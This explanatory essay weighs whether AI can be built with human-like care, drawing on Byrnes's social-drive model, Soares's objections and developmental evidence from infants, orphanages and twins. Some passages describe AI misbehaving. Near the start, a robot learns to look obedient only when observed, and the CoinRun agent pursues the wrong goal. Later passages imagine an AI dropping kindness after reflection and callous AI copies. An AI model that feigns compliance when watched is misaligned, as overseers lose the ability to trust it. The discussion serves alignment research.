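Suppose you tried to give a robot the same sort of pride by secretly pressing a reward button whenever you noticed it following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting you to notice it following rules, rather than wanting to follow them. Following or breaking rules unobserved doesn't affect its reward, and it still gets the reward if it finds a way to look obedient while doing as it likes. The CoinRun agent also learned the wrong goal, running to the end of the level instead of to the coin, but it at least was not learning to fool anyone.

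Byrnes calls a reward function like this "behaviorist", meaning that it responds to what the learner does and not to what it is thinking. He says nearly all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist. Human Approval Reward also responds to thoughts. If you consider pocketing money that a stranger has dropped, and picture how a friend would look at you, your hypothalamus produces an unpleasant signal immediately, even if the friend is far away and would never find out. According to Byrnes, this eventually makes most people want to be honest, as well as to look honest. It also lets them disapprove of their own desires, as when somebody wants a cigarette and wishes they didn't.

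The argument about the robot follows fairly directly from how reinforcement learning works. The claim that a single approval signal explains human norms is less convincing. A commenter on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's companion essay, pointed out that approval can explain why people follow a norm but not why anyone first punished others for breaking one, since punishing earns no approval until it is an established habit.

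Byrnes replied by proposing two stages. In the first, people get angry when they are in each other's way, like two sisters who have to share a dinner when one wants pizza and the other sushi. Everybody sees enough of this to learn that anger at a person usually means dislike of what the person is doing. In the second stage, getting angry at a liar becomes a good way to show people who love honesty that you love it too. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how the anger in the first stage arises.

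Other researchers think the brain has mechanisms specifically for norms. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, in *Emotion Researcher*, describes mechanisms for learning a society's rules, following them and punishing people who break them. If these researchers are right, an engineer who copied only Approval Reward might get an AI that cared about its reputation but had no particular attachment to rules.

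### How much of this is neuroscience

Byrnes is very confident that the brain has innate detectors for other members of the species and circuits that learn to predict when the detectors will fire. He feels "pretty good" about the steps involving attention and the brief reading of another person's feelings. His account of the circuit for compassion and spite is newer and more speculative, and he says it is oversimplified at best.

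Experiments on mice support the idea that small innate circuits can drive social behaviour. According to The Transmitter's *Newly found hypothalamus circuits shape bullying behaviors in mice*, switching on certain cells in one part of the hypothalamus makes male mice aggressive, and activity in the region also helps weaker mice learn to avoid bullies. Brains evidently also mark other individuals as good or bad in some way. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* discusses how company may turn from attractive to aversive the longer an animal is isolated.

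Nobody has found the cells that Byrnes's friend-or-enemy switch would require. He models the switch on hunger, in which one group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry, a neighbouring group is active when it is full, and each inhibits the other. He guesses that the social version is somewhere among the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. This will be hard to check. A researcher told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, that the human hypothalamus is so small that it is hard to image with functional magnetic resonance imaging, the standard way to observe activity in a living human brain.

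Watching someone in pain activates much of the same brain network as being in pain. This is the best-known human evidence, but it also can't decide between Millidge and Byrnes, because both expect it. They disagree about what keeps the response tied to motivation over the years. A better test would follow an animal or an artificial agent that had overlapping concepts of self and other but no social reward, and see whether its concern for others faded.

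### Would another kind of mind get there?

The pessimists' objection is broader than the dispute about circuits. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares (2022) argues against the hope that a mind that grows up among other agents and is rewarded for playing nicely would come to value kindness much as people do. The hope has some support, since sociopaths haven't taken over the human population and people who only pretend to care often get caught. Soares gives four reasons for rejecting it.

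On one account, kind ancestors had more children, presumably because they found allies more easily and needed less proof before trusting each other. Sharing others' goals is only one way to get those benefits. A creature could also build a long record of honesty, have a mind that others can inspect, or merge with its allies.

He also argues that human kindness has many settings, such as how far people take on others' goals, how long their patience lasts, and which kinds of cheating make them angry. Evolution fixed these settings under very particular conditions, in brains with slow neurons and a limited supply of calories. A very different mind could have different settings for all of these and end up with something that people wouldn't recognise as nice. We know to watch for the ways power corrupts people, but some other sort of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had thought to guard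 against.

Soares also thinks that empathy depends on a quirk of the human brain. People probably use the same machinery to model themselves and each other, so thinking about another person's pain can easily trigger their own. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or might spread the functions of pain across many separate parts. The same training could then teach it something other than empathy.

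Any kindness an AI picked up might not survive reflection. Suppose it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It notices the inconsistency, as people do when they learn that they would save a drowning child nearby but not a distant one. It could resolve this by caring about distant people as well, or by dropping the kindness altogether. Soares gives a more hopeful human example, in which someone enjoys being snide about their opponents, has a faint doubt about it, and gives it up on reflection. The doubt prevailed even though it was much weaker than the pleasure, so the strength of an AI's early kindness may be a poor predictor of what it will value after reflection.

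Yudkowsky and Soares developed the point about empathy in 2025, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If early primates did predict each other by using their own brains as templates, that would explain why you wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe, because imagining being that person affects your own feelings. An AI has no toes or pain signals, so it can't work out what a hurt toe feels like by imagining its own.

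They compare expecting sympathy from other minds to having seen only living arms and assuming that a robot arm must have soft skin and blood. They think even other evolved creatures might lack general kindness. Aliens who became good at arithmetic before they became sociable might have an exact instinct for kinship, which counted one relative as a half and another as an eighth and left strangers out.

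Byrnes's objection to Millidge also applies to this explanation. If wincing at another person's pain is only a side effect of understanding them, learning should eliminate it, or at least stop it from leading to real sacrifices. Something must preserve the reaction, and whatever does so may matter more for AI than the shortcut itself. An AI that understood others by using itself as a template would also presumably find it easiest to feel sympathy for copies of itself.

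But a template can be designed rather than evolved. In 2024, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues designed EMOTE, a method that lets an artificial agent use its own learned values to work out what another agent wants. If one agent likes green balls and the other likes red ones, the first can treat the other's red balls as equivalent to its own green ones. This covers only the understanding half of empathy, since an agent can also use its knowledge of what somebody wants to exploit them, as con artists do.

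A more general reply to Soares is that nobody needs to repeat human evolution to produce kindness. Famine, tribal politics and the limits of DNA explain how brains came to have their design, but the design itself makes people kind, and engineers could copy it with the tools they already use to build neural networks. If kindness requires shared circuits for self and other, engineers would have to build those in.

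This reply seems to answer the first two of Soares's reasons well, since they are mainly about how unlikely kindness is to arise on its own. Some who make the reply agree with him about that. It turns his third reason into a research problem, but it does less to address reflection. An AI that already valued kindness, and was glad that it did, would probably try not to reason its way out of it, but someone has to get it to that point first. The reply also assumes that researchers know what to copy, when so far they have a sketch of a circuit and nobody has found its central switch.

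### What to copy and what to leave out

Byrnes has gone furthest in asking which human social drives to copy into an AI. In his 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he supposes that someone has built a powerful AI that learns the way brains do but is so far ruthless, and its makers want to know what reward function to give it. He would begin with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out their hostile counterparts by locking the friend-or-enemy setting on "friend". He isn't worried that such an AI would be a pushover, because it could stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victims without wanting the bully to suffer.

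Even spite may be hard to leave out entirely. In his account, the brain reads other people's emotions by briefly simulating them. An AI incapable of spite might misread spiteful people, so it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself. An AI that wanted only to maximise people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip, or replace humanity with something that could feel more pleasure. This is a problem for Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, who defines kindness as altruism that aims to maximise the reward of others. In people, Byrnes thinks, Approval Reward holds sympathy back, because most of us would be ashamed to drug our friends into bliss against their wishes. An AI would need the two in some workable balance, and nobody knows what the right strengths are. (He is also unsure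 how much of this would survive if the AI became vastly more powerful than the people whose approval it wanted.)

How the AI acquires its pride also matters. Someone may become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who do. Byrnes distrusts the first route for AI. An AI that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the person would react immediately to how it seemed. His favourite plan, which he expects to fail, is instead to give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and hope that this grows into pride in finding things out and telling people the truth.

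Human sympathy depends on crude detectors for faces, voices, movement and touch. These reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people differ about the cases in between and can change their minds. Somebody who has always thought of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an essay or making a new friend. An AI with similar drives could care about too few things and be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. It could also care about too many, and spend resources that humans needed on the welfare of teddy bears.

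More accurate detectors wouldn't fully solve this, because sympathy also creates a motive to care about fewer people. Thinking about another person's suffering is unpleasant. Helping can relieve the feeling, but it is often easier to look away, or to decide that the person is fine, doesn't matter much, or deserves it. *Social drives 1* describes people doing all of these. Approval Reward counteracts this motive, since most of us like to think of ourselves as compassionate. An AI whose reward fell whenever it thought about unhappy people could likewise avoid the loss by making them happier or by ceasing to regard them as people. Fixing the setting on "friend" would keep the AI from treating them as enemies, but it could still ignore them.

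Byrnes would use ordinary machine learning to build the detectors, which would recognise human faces and speech. He leans towards tuning the AI to care about people and not about animals, whose welfare would then depend on how much people wanted them to do well. The programmers would also have to decide whether to keep correcting the AI's reactions after training. If they continue, new technology may eventually create cases where their labels no longer match what they meant. If they stop, the AI's picture of the world will keep changing, and the old corrections may come to mean something else. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept and tentatively prefers to keep correcting.

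## Infants and toddlers who help

Byrnes and Millidge disagree about where sympathy comes from, but on either account it should appear early in life. If nearly every child shows concern for others before anyone has taught them much, that supports the claim that care develops reliably in ordinary brains. Psychologists have looked for signs of this concern in babies as young as six months, who can't help anyone yet but can reach for a toy.

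### Choosing the helper

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed babies of 6 and 10 months a wooden shape with large eyes as it tried and failed to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape, the helper, pushed the climber up from below, and sometimes a third, the hinderer, pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the baby the helper and the hinderer. All 12 younger babies and 14 of the 16 older ones reached for the helper. If the babies had chosen at random, the chance of at least 26 of the 28 choosing the helper would have been about 1 in 660,000. Hamlin and colleagues took this as support for the view that judging others by their behaviour is a biological adaptation, and suggested that it may be a foundation for morality.

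Attempts to repeat the experiment have mostly failed to reproduce its result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. A sample of 32 could easily miss a modest preference. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, report ManyBabies 4, a much larger replication by 37 laboratories on five continents. It tested 1,018 infants and had usable data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. About 49% chose the helper. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. With nearly 300 infants in each version, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the results rule out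 a preference anywhere near the original one, at least with this hill.

McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, review ten years of these joint projects and say it is hard to tell whether the preference for helpers doesn't exist, the method failed to detect it, or the pandemic interfered. They also warn that many infant measures are unreliable, so the same baby might choose differently on another day. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that infants did prefer helpers in a scene with a ball instead of a hill, when the experimenters measured where infants looked instead of what they grabbed. The question is still open, so the 2007 result is not a sound basis for an argument about AI.

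Even a solid preference for helpers would be weak evidence of care, because a selfish person also has good reason to like helpful people. Hamlin and colleagues describe the ability to evaluate others as a way for social animals to identify who may help or harm them.

### Picking up the marker

Helping is better evidence, and children start doing it soon after their first birthday. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested whether 24 children aged 18 months would help a man they had just met with ten different problems. In one he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, and in another he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while his hands were full of magazines. For each problem, half the children saw a version in which he didn't need help, such as one where he threw the marker on the floor on purpose. These versions served as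 a control, because a child who simply enjoyed fetching things would fetch the marker either way.

In six of the ten tasks, the children performed the helpful action significantly more often when he needed it. They took about five seconds on average to help, and 84% of the helpful acts came within the first ten seconds, before he had looked at the child or said anything about his problem. He didn't praise or reward them.

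Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once, though each had five tasks in which the man needed help, so helping once was easy to achieve. A later experiment by the same psychologists better shows how much children vary. They looked for 20-month-olds who would pick up dropped objects five times in at most twelve tries, and found 36. Another eight children wouldn't leave their parent, five moved about the room but never helped, and five helped between one and four times. So two thirds of the children met the standard, or nearly four in five of those who left their parent's side. Shyness probably explains many of the failures, but this is still some way from care that is robust across people.

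Chimpanzees help too. Three raised by people fetched out-of-reach objects for a familiar keeper, though they didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem. Keepers had rewarded these three for handing over things they were holding, which weakens the evidence a little. But *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped a human stranger as much as infants did, with or without a reward. This makes it more plausible that some of the tendency to help is older than human child-rearing. Chimpanzees are also fiercely competitive with one another, which is a reason not to expect too much from the tendency.

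### Paying toddlers to help

For an experiment on rewards, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, divided the 36 children who met the standard into three groups of twelve. Each time a child in one group handed back a dropped object, the experimenter gave the child a cube that made a pleasant jingling noise when dropped into a machine. She thanked and praised the children in another group, and she took the object from those in the last group without speaking. After helping five times, every child had nine more chances to help, now without cubes or praise. A musical toy was in the far corner, and the children usually had to leave it to help.

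Children who had received nothing helped on 89% of these later trials, and those who had received praise helped on 81%, which is not a reliable difference. Those who had received cubes helped on only 53%, and two of them stopped helping altogether.

The prediction errors described earlier easily explain some drop in helping, since a child who expects a cube and doesn't get one is disappointed. They less easily explain why the rewarded children ended up helping less than children who had never received anything. Suppose helping is worth 1 to a toddler for its own sake and a cube adds another 1. With cubes, the toddler's estimate of what helping is worth climbs from 1 towards 2. When the cubes stop, it falls back towards 1, where the unrewarded children were all along. A simple learner of this kind should never end up helping less than the unrewarded children.

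Warneken and Tomasello attribute the result to overjustification. A child who is rewarded for something they already liked doing may start doing it for the reward, then lose interest when the rewards stop. Psychologists had already found this effect with drawing in children aged three to five. Twelve toddlers per group is a small sample, but the effect also appears with sharing. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, tested 96 children and found them less willing to share when it left them with less for themselves if they had earlier received a material reward for sharing equally.

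This evidence does not refute the idea that human values grow out of reward. A cube is not one of Byrnes's innate reward signals, and those signals may already reward helping. In *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026) report that toddlers showed more happiness when they gave things to others than when they gave things to themselves, and more when they did the giving than when they only watched.

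The cube result weakens the simpler view that rewarding a behavior produces more of it. The same act, followed by the same cube, could teach a child either that people need help or that adults give rewards for markers. AI developers write the reward function itself, so their signals resemble innate rewards more than cubes, but they face a version of the same problem, as the CoinRun agent showed.

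Praise did not increase helping, which is some evidence against the view that approval is the main source of early kindness. However, with helping at 89%, there was little room for an increase. Warneken (2015) also reviews evidence that young children help whether or not anyone is watching. If Byrnes's Approval Reward drives most adult morality, it may only become dominant after the toddler years.

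### Wanting somebody to be helped

A toddler who hands a man a marker might want him to have it, or might want to be the one who gives it. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, tried to tell these motives apart by measuring children's pupils, which widen with arousal. They showed 36 two-year-olds a man who dropped a crayon or a can he needed. Twelve of the children were free to help, and ten of them did. Parents held back the other 24, half of whom saw another adult pick up the object and half of whom saw the man give up.

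The experimenters measured pupil size before and after, while the children looked at pictures of bubbles. Pupils widened by 11% on average when nobody had helped the man, but by only 4% when somebody had, and it made no difference whether the helper was the child or the other adult. If the children had wanted credit, they should have stayed aroused when the other adult helped instead. Hepach and colleagues conclude that the children were concerned about the man. In Byrnes's terms, this looks more like Sympathy Reward than Approval Reward.

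Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, object that pupils also widen with surprise, attention and mental effort. A child who wants to see tasks finished would be just as unsettled by a tower missing its last can, and a child who hoped to join in might calm down once the chance had gone. Hepach and colleagues had anticipated the point about unfinished tasks, citing an experiment in which toddlers were more likely to help people they felt sorry for, which a wish to see tasks finished wouldn't predict alone.

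Two of the follow-up studies give Pletti and colleagues stronger evidence. In one, the experimenters scattered twelve objects on the floor, only six of which the adult needed. Children with wider pupils started picking things up sooner, but children who picked up a useful object first had no wider pupils than the others, and children kept going after they had collected all the useful ones. Together, these results make the helping look a lot like a game. In the other study, children believed they had spilled water on the experimenter's things, and this time they stayed aroused if another adult fetched the towel before they could. The original researchers interpreted this as guilt, which seems natural, but guilt is partly about oneself and would fit Approval Reward quite well.

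The two-year-olds were probably moved by some mixture of sympathy, sociability and wanting to make amends. An engineer hoping to copy only the sympathy would need to distinguish these motives, and couldn't do so from pupil size alone.

### How much a toddler has already learned

Optimists would like early helping to show that a learning brain easily acquires care, while Byrnes would attribute it to an innate drive. The experiments are compatible with both explanations, because an 18-month-old has already learned a great deal. At Pope's rate of two learning updates a second, a child that age has had about 95 million.

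Warneken and Tomasello think that children this young have had little spoken encouragement to help, and that many of the tasks, as well as the man who needed help, were new to them. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) report that encouragement from a parent in the laboratory didn't increase helping, although they note that a study of helping at home suggests the opposite. The laboratory result shows that toddlers don't need prompting at the time, but not how a year of handing objects back and forth with a delighted parent had already affected them. Pletti and colleagues stress how persistently adults draw infants into joint activities, until taking part becomes enjoyable in itself. It would be unethical to raise infants without such contact to see whether they still helped, though neglectful orphanages have come close to raising children this way.

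According to the review *A construct divided*, mothers in Peru and India, among other places, say that their children begin to help between 14 and 17 months. Peruvian and Indian children mostly help with housework, while Canadian children also do things like dress themselves and put away toys. *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* also found helping in a small rural society. So early helping doesn't depend on one style of upbringing, though it could still depend on something all these upbringings provide, such as adults who respond to the child.

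### When generosity has a price

A toddler who hands back a marker gives up a few seconds and perhaps a turn on a musical toy. *Children consider others’ need and reputation in costly sharing decisions* (2025) reports that children usually help reliably at 18 months, start sharing in the preschool years when they lose nothing by it, and only later give away things they want.

*Comparing children’s sharing tendencies across diverse human societies* (Jarrett, 2013) describes a study in which Bailey House and colleagues gave a simple game to 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, including Los Angeles, Shuar communities in Ecuador and a Fijian island group. In the costly version, a child could choose two rewards for themselves and none for another child, or one for each of them. Up to about the age of seven, children in all six societies behaved much alike. Part of this similarity was that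 children in every society became less willing to give up the extra reward as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged as children's choices moved closer to those of the adults around them.

Other experiments show less generosity in young children. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) cites a study of 3- and 5-year-olds from seven cultural groups who could divide six or seven pieces of food with the experimenter. In four of the groups, the most common choice was to keep everything. When the items were more valuable, children of both ages were overwhelmingly selfish in all but one group.

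Children show a similar split in fairness between what they give up for themselves and what they give up for others. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15, who could accept an uneven division of sweets or reject it so that neither child got any. In every society, children came to reject divisions that gave the other child more, but older children in only three of the seven also rejected divisions that favoured themselves. An aversion to getting less than others seems to develop nearly everywhere, while concern about others getting less apparently depends more on culture.

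This limits what toddlers can contribute to the argument from human care. They are good evidence that most children become willing to help when it takes little effort, but poor evidence that this willingness stays robust across situations when kindness requires sacrifice. They provide almost no evidence about how people use power, because the toddler is by far the weaker party and the man with the marker could have stood up and fetched it himself.

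Children's readiness to pick up local rules may be the trait that develops most uniformly across societies. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in eight societies, adults' generosity followed what others in their society considered right. Children's responsiveness to new norms developed in much the same way in all eight, and their generosity came to differ between societies at about the same age. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) reports that children changed their behaviour after only a brief exposure to a new group's habits.

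This fits the usury example from Barnett and colleagues, in which children take on the values around them, whether or not those values are caring. But absorbing a norm isn't quite the same as wanting to follow it. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026) describes an experiment in which German children aged six to nine shared more when an adult told them to share as they thought they should than when the adult told them to share as they wished.

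## When care fails to develop

Nearly all the toddlers in the helping experiments had an adult at home who responded to them, but most children in Romania's orphanages had no such adult. The orphanages gave infants food and shelter but had so few carers that each child got little attention. If almost any human brain comes to care about others, most of these children should have done so anyway, but if care depends heavily on how adults behave, many should have ended up without it.

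### The Romanian orphanages

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. Researchers screened 187 young children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They divided the other 136 into two equal groups by drawing slips from a hat, because foster parents who chose for themselves might have picked the friendliest babies. Children in one group moved to foster families at an average age of about 22 months. Bucharest had very little foster care, so the researchers recruited 56 families and social workers supported them. The other group received "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution.

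The researchers did not keep any child in an institution for the sake of the study, and by age 18 all but 13 of the care-as-usual children had moved into families. The trial therefore mostly compares children who moved into families early with children who moved later, so it probably underestimates the harm institutions do.

Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, studied callous-unemotional traits, meaning low levels of guilt, empathy and concern for others. These traits can change, and a child who has them won't necessarily become a psychopathic adult. The study assessed 95 of the children who had started life in institutions, at age twelve, along with 50 who had never lived in one. The children from institutions were more callous on average. Among boys, foster care reduced the difference.

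Researchers had also observed how carers treated the children at 42 months. The boys' later scores depended on whether carers had responded when the boys were distressed, and general warmth didn't explain the effect. This is suggestive, since a child whose carer comes when he cries has at least seen how someone can respond to another person's pain. But nobody assigned responsive carers at random, and some boys may have been easier to comfort.

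The result is also less solid than it first looks. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, point out that the average scores of the two trial groups did not differ significantly when boys and girls were analysed together. Care-as-usual children were 7.2 times as likely to score above a high cut-off, but this ratio is very imprecise because few children in a sample this small can have scored that high.

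Later follow-ups provide less direct evidence about caring. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines 7,088 observations up to the age of 18 and reports that foster care helped most with IQ and with disorders of attachment, such as a failure to seek comfort from anyone. Foster care had no overall effect on aggression and similar problems, though an effect appeared in adolescence. In *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, Hedrih (2026) describes an assessment of participants' everyday skills, including social skills, when they were nearly 19. On average, the foster care group functioned at the level of 15.2-year-olds and the care-as-usual group at the level of 12.5-year-olds. Both groups were well behind young people who had never lived in an institution.

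The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania, most of them from orphanages. The children were not randomly assigned to different lengths of time in institutions, but they left Romania at ages ranging from a few weeks to three and a half years. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who had spent more than six months in an institution had a higher risk of several problems, including autistic features and indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers. The autistic features often lasted into adulthood, even among those adopted into stable and well-off homes.

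The pattern for callousness was less clear. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous-unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, studied the adoptees at about 15 and found that the most callous fifth had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the rest, though the difference was close to significant. Of the 22 adolescents whose parents rated them highly callous and who had a psychiatric assessment, 19 did not have conduct disorder, the diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking. Kumsta and colleagues suggest that protective families may have kept the callousness from turning into bad behaviour. If so, a lack of concern for others can go largely unnoticed while a person lives in comfortable circumstances.

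Byrnes can accept these findings, since he had allowed that parents can ruin a child through isolation. Belrose and Pope can point to the boys with responsive carers. More encouragingly for optimists, Pasalich and colleagues note that many children who grow up in institutions or foster care show ordinary empathy for their age. Learning to care seems to require less from adults than one might fear, at least in a human brain. But even the worst orphanage had some staff and other children, so these studies can't show what would happen with no company at all.

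### Counting people who lack concern

Some people from ordinary homes also lack concern for others. The extreme form is usually called psychopathy, which combines callousness with traits such as deceitfulness and impulsiveness. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) pooled 15 studies with a total of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. They estimated that 4.5% were psychopathic, with an uncertainty range of 1.6% to 7.9%. Rates in individual samples ranged from zero to 21%.

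Much of this spread comes from how researchers measure psychopathy. With the standard instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, an assessor scores twenty items from an interview and the person's records, and a total of 30 out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy. Robert Hare developed the checklist by studying prisoners, and some items concern juvenile delinquency and breaches of parole. A cold, manipulative accountant who has never broken the law gets no points on those items. Studies that used the checklist or its short version found a combined rate of 1.2%, while studies that used other methods, mostly questionnaires, found 5.4%.

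The questionnaires have a different problem. Three of the studies counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above the average of a reference group. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the reference group will always exceed that cutoff, however caring or callous its members are overall, so the choice of cutoff partly determines the estimate. Most evidence suggests that psychopathy shades gradually into normal personality, so there is no natural cutoff to use instead, just as there is no natural height at which people become tall.

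The rate also varied with the type of sample, from 1.9% in the general community to 8.1% among students and 12.9% among employees of various organisations, including managers. The last figure comes from only three studies with 668 people. Once Sanz-García and colleagues controlled for sample type, the choice of instrument no longer made a statistically significant difference, though it came close.

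One in a hundred is a reasonable round estimate of how many people severely fail to develop care, though the estimate is probably low. At that rate, care usually develops, but it isn't robust across people.

### Twins and injured brains

If parents were the main reason why some children become callous, children who grow up in the same home should resemble each other whatever their genes. Twin studies test this. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest version of the method,

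heritability = 2 × (r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. The effect of the shared home is 2r₂ − r₁. Correlations of 0.73 and 0.395, for instance, give a heritability of 0.67 and leave only 0.06 for the home. The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that matter.

Essi Viding and colleagues applied a version of this method in 2005 to seven-year-olds whose teachers had rated them. According to *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, they attributed 67% of the gap between very callous children and the average to genes, and about 6% to the shared home. The genetic share was 81% for children who were both callous and antisocial, but only 30% for antisocial children who weren't callous, for whom the home accounted for about as much. These estimates are very uncertain,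 but larger studies have also found that callousness is strongly heritable. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 pairs of twins from age 7 to 16. Genes explained 76.5% of the differences in the twins' starting level of these traits but only 43.6% of the differences in how the traits then changed, so experience also had considerable influence.

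This is compatible with the orphanage results, because heritability describes differences between people within the range of surroundings a study covers. Few twins in these samples can have grown up in anything like a Romanian orphanage. Similarly, genes explain most differences in height among well-fed children, yet the Bucharest children who went to foster families also grew larger than those who stayed in institutions. Nearly all ordinary homes may supply what children need from adults to become caring, in which case the remaining differences would be mostly genetic.

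Callousness may also develop in more than one way. Pasalich and colleagues describe a primary form, in which children respond weakly to emotion for largely genetic reasons, and a secondary form, in which more sensitive children have learned to switch off their feelings after abuse or neglect. The primary form fits Byrnes's view of psychopathy as the absence of an innate reward signal. The secondary form is harder to reconcile with the hope that the right signals will be enough, because these children presumably had the signals and learned to shut them out.

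Brain injury is another cause. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults, aged 20 and 23, who in early childhood had suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* reports that both lacked empathy and behaved amorally. Similar cases go back to 1948, and *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that such patients often keep most of their other mental abilities, which suggests that intelligence alone doesn't produce care.

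Young brains often recover well from injury, and other researchers have found that early damage to this region harms general thinking less than late damage does. But early damage harms social and moral reasoning more. A plausible explanation is that people need this region to learn how to treat others, and that someone who loses it later keeps some of what they have learned. In Byrnes's division of the brain, the damage is in the learning subsystem, not in the circuits that issue innate rewards. An engineer could therefore copy the reward signals correctly and still get a callous AI if the learner lacked whatever this region contributes.

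Two patients are a very small sample, and doctors write up the patients who develop problems. A child with the same injury who grew up kind might never have come to anyone's attention.

### A thousand minds

Suppose that 1 mind in 100 lacks ordinary concern for others, and that somebody creates 1,000 minds. If each develops independently, as human children more or less do, the chance that all of them have ordinary concern is

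0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. If the 1,000 minds are copies of a single mind, the chance is 0.99. The average number of uncaring minds is 10 in both cases, but the risks are completely different. With independent minds, you can be nearly certain of getting some bad ones and just as certain that several hundred decent ones will be around to restrain them. With copies, you will probably get no bad ones at all, but there is a 1% chance that every one of them is bad.

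Human societies have long dealt with people who fail independently of one another. They use locks, courts and gossip, which work because most people want them to. The same arrangement could work for 1,000 separately trained AIs, provided that ten bad ones can't do irreparable damage before the others stop them. If a single bad one could, the failure rate would have to be far lower, at most about 1 in 100,000 for a 99% chance that all 1,000 are fine.

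Copies are closer to how companies build AI now, since they train a model once and run it many times. Courts and gossip are much less useful here, because the copies that should report a bad one would share its values. (The copies do receive different instructions and work in different situations, so they won't all behave alike.) Ten separately trained models with 100 copies each would be an intermediate case. If each model has a 0.99 chance of being fine, the chance that all ten are fine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and if one fails there are nine others to notice. But that assumes the models fail independently, and models trained on similar text with similar methods might well fail together.

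Optimists have a good reply that follows from Belrose and Pope's comparison between developers and parents. Parents have one child at a time and can't start again, whereas a developer can test an AI in thousands of situations before releasing it, and can discard it or train it further if it does badly. Copies make this easier, because examining one carefully covers all of them.

The gain from testing could be large. If 1 mind in 100 is uncaring, and a test catches 90% of uncaring minds and wrongly rejects 5% of caring ones, only about 1 in 940 of the minds that pass will be uncaring. The chance that 1,000 separately trained minds are all caring would be 0.00004 without the test and about 0.35 if they had all passed it. If they had also passed a second, equally accurate test whose errors were unrelated to the first's, the chance would be about 0.89.

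Tests with unrelated blind spots are hard to find, however. Hervey Cleckley, whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, listed superficial charm and good intelligence among its features, and someone who can mislead one interviewer can probably mislead the next. A test only for bad behaviour in a comfortable home would also have passed most of the callous adoptees without conduct disorder. A developer can at least test a model in a much wider range of situations than a psychologist can test a person.

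Correction may also depend on timing. Foster care that began at around 22 months made a difference to boys, but Pasalich and colleagues also describe a trial in which six weeks of compassion training didn't reduce self-reported callousness among adolescents in foster care. A developer who finds a problem late can retrain from an earlier stage, which no parent can do. This helps only if the developer knows what to change, and the human evidence so far offers little guidance beyond responding to a child's distress.

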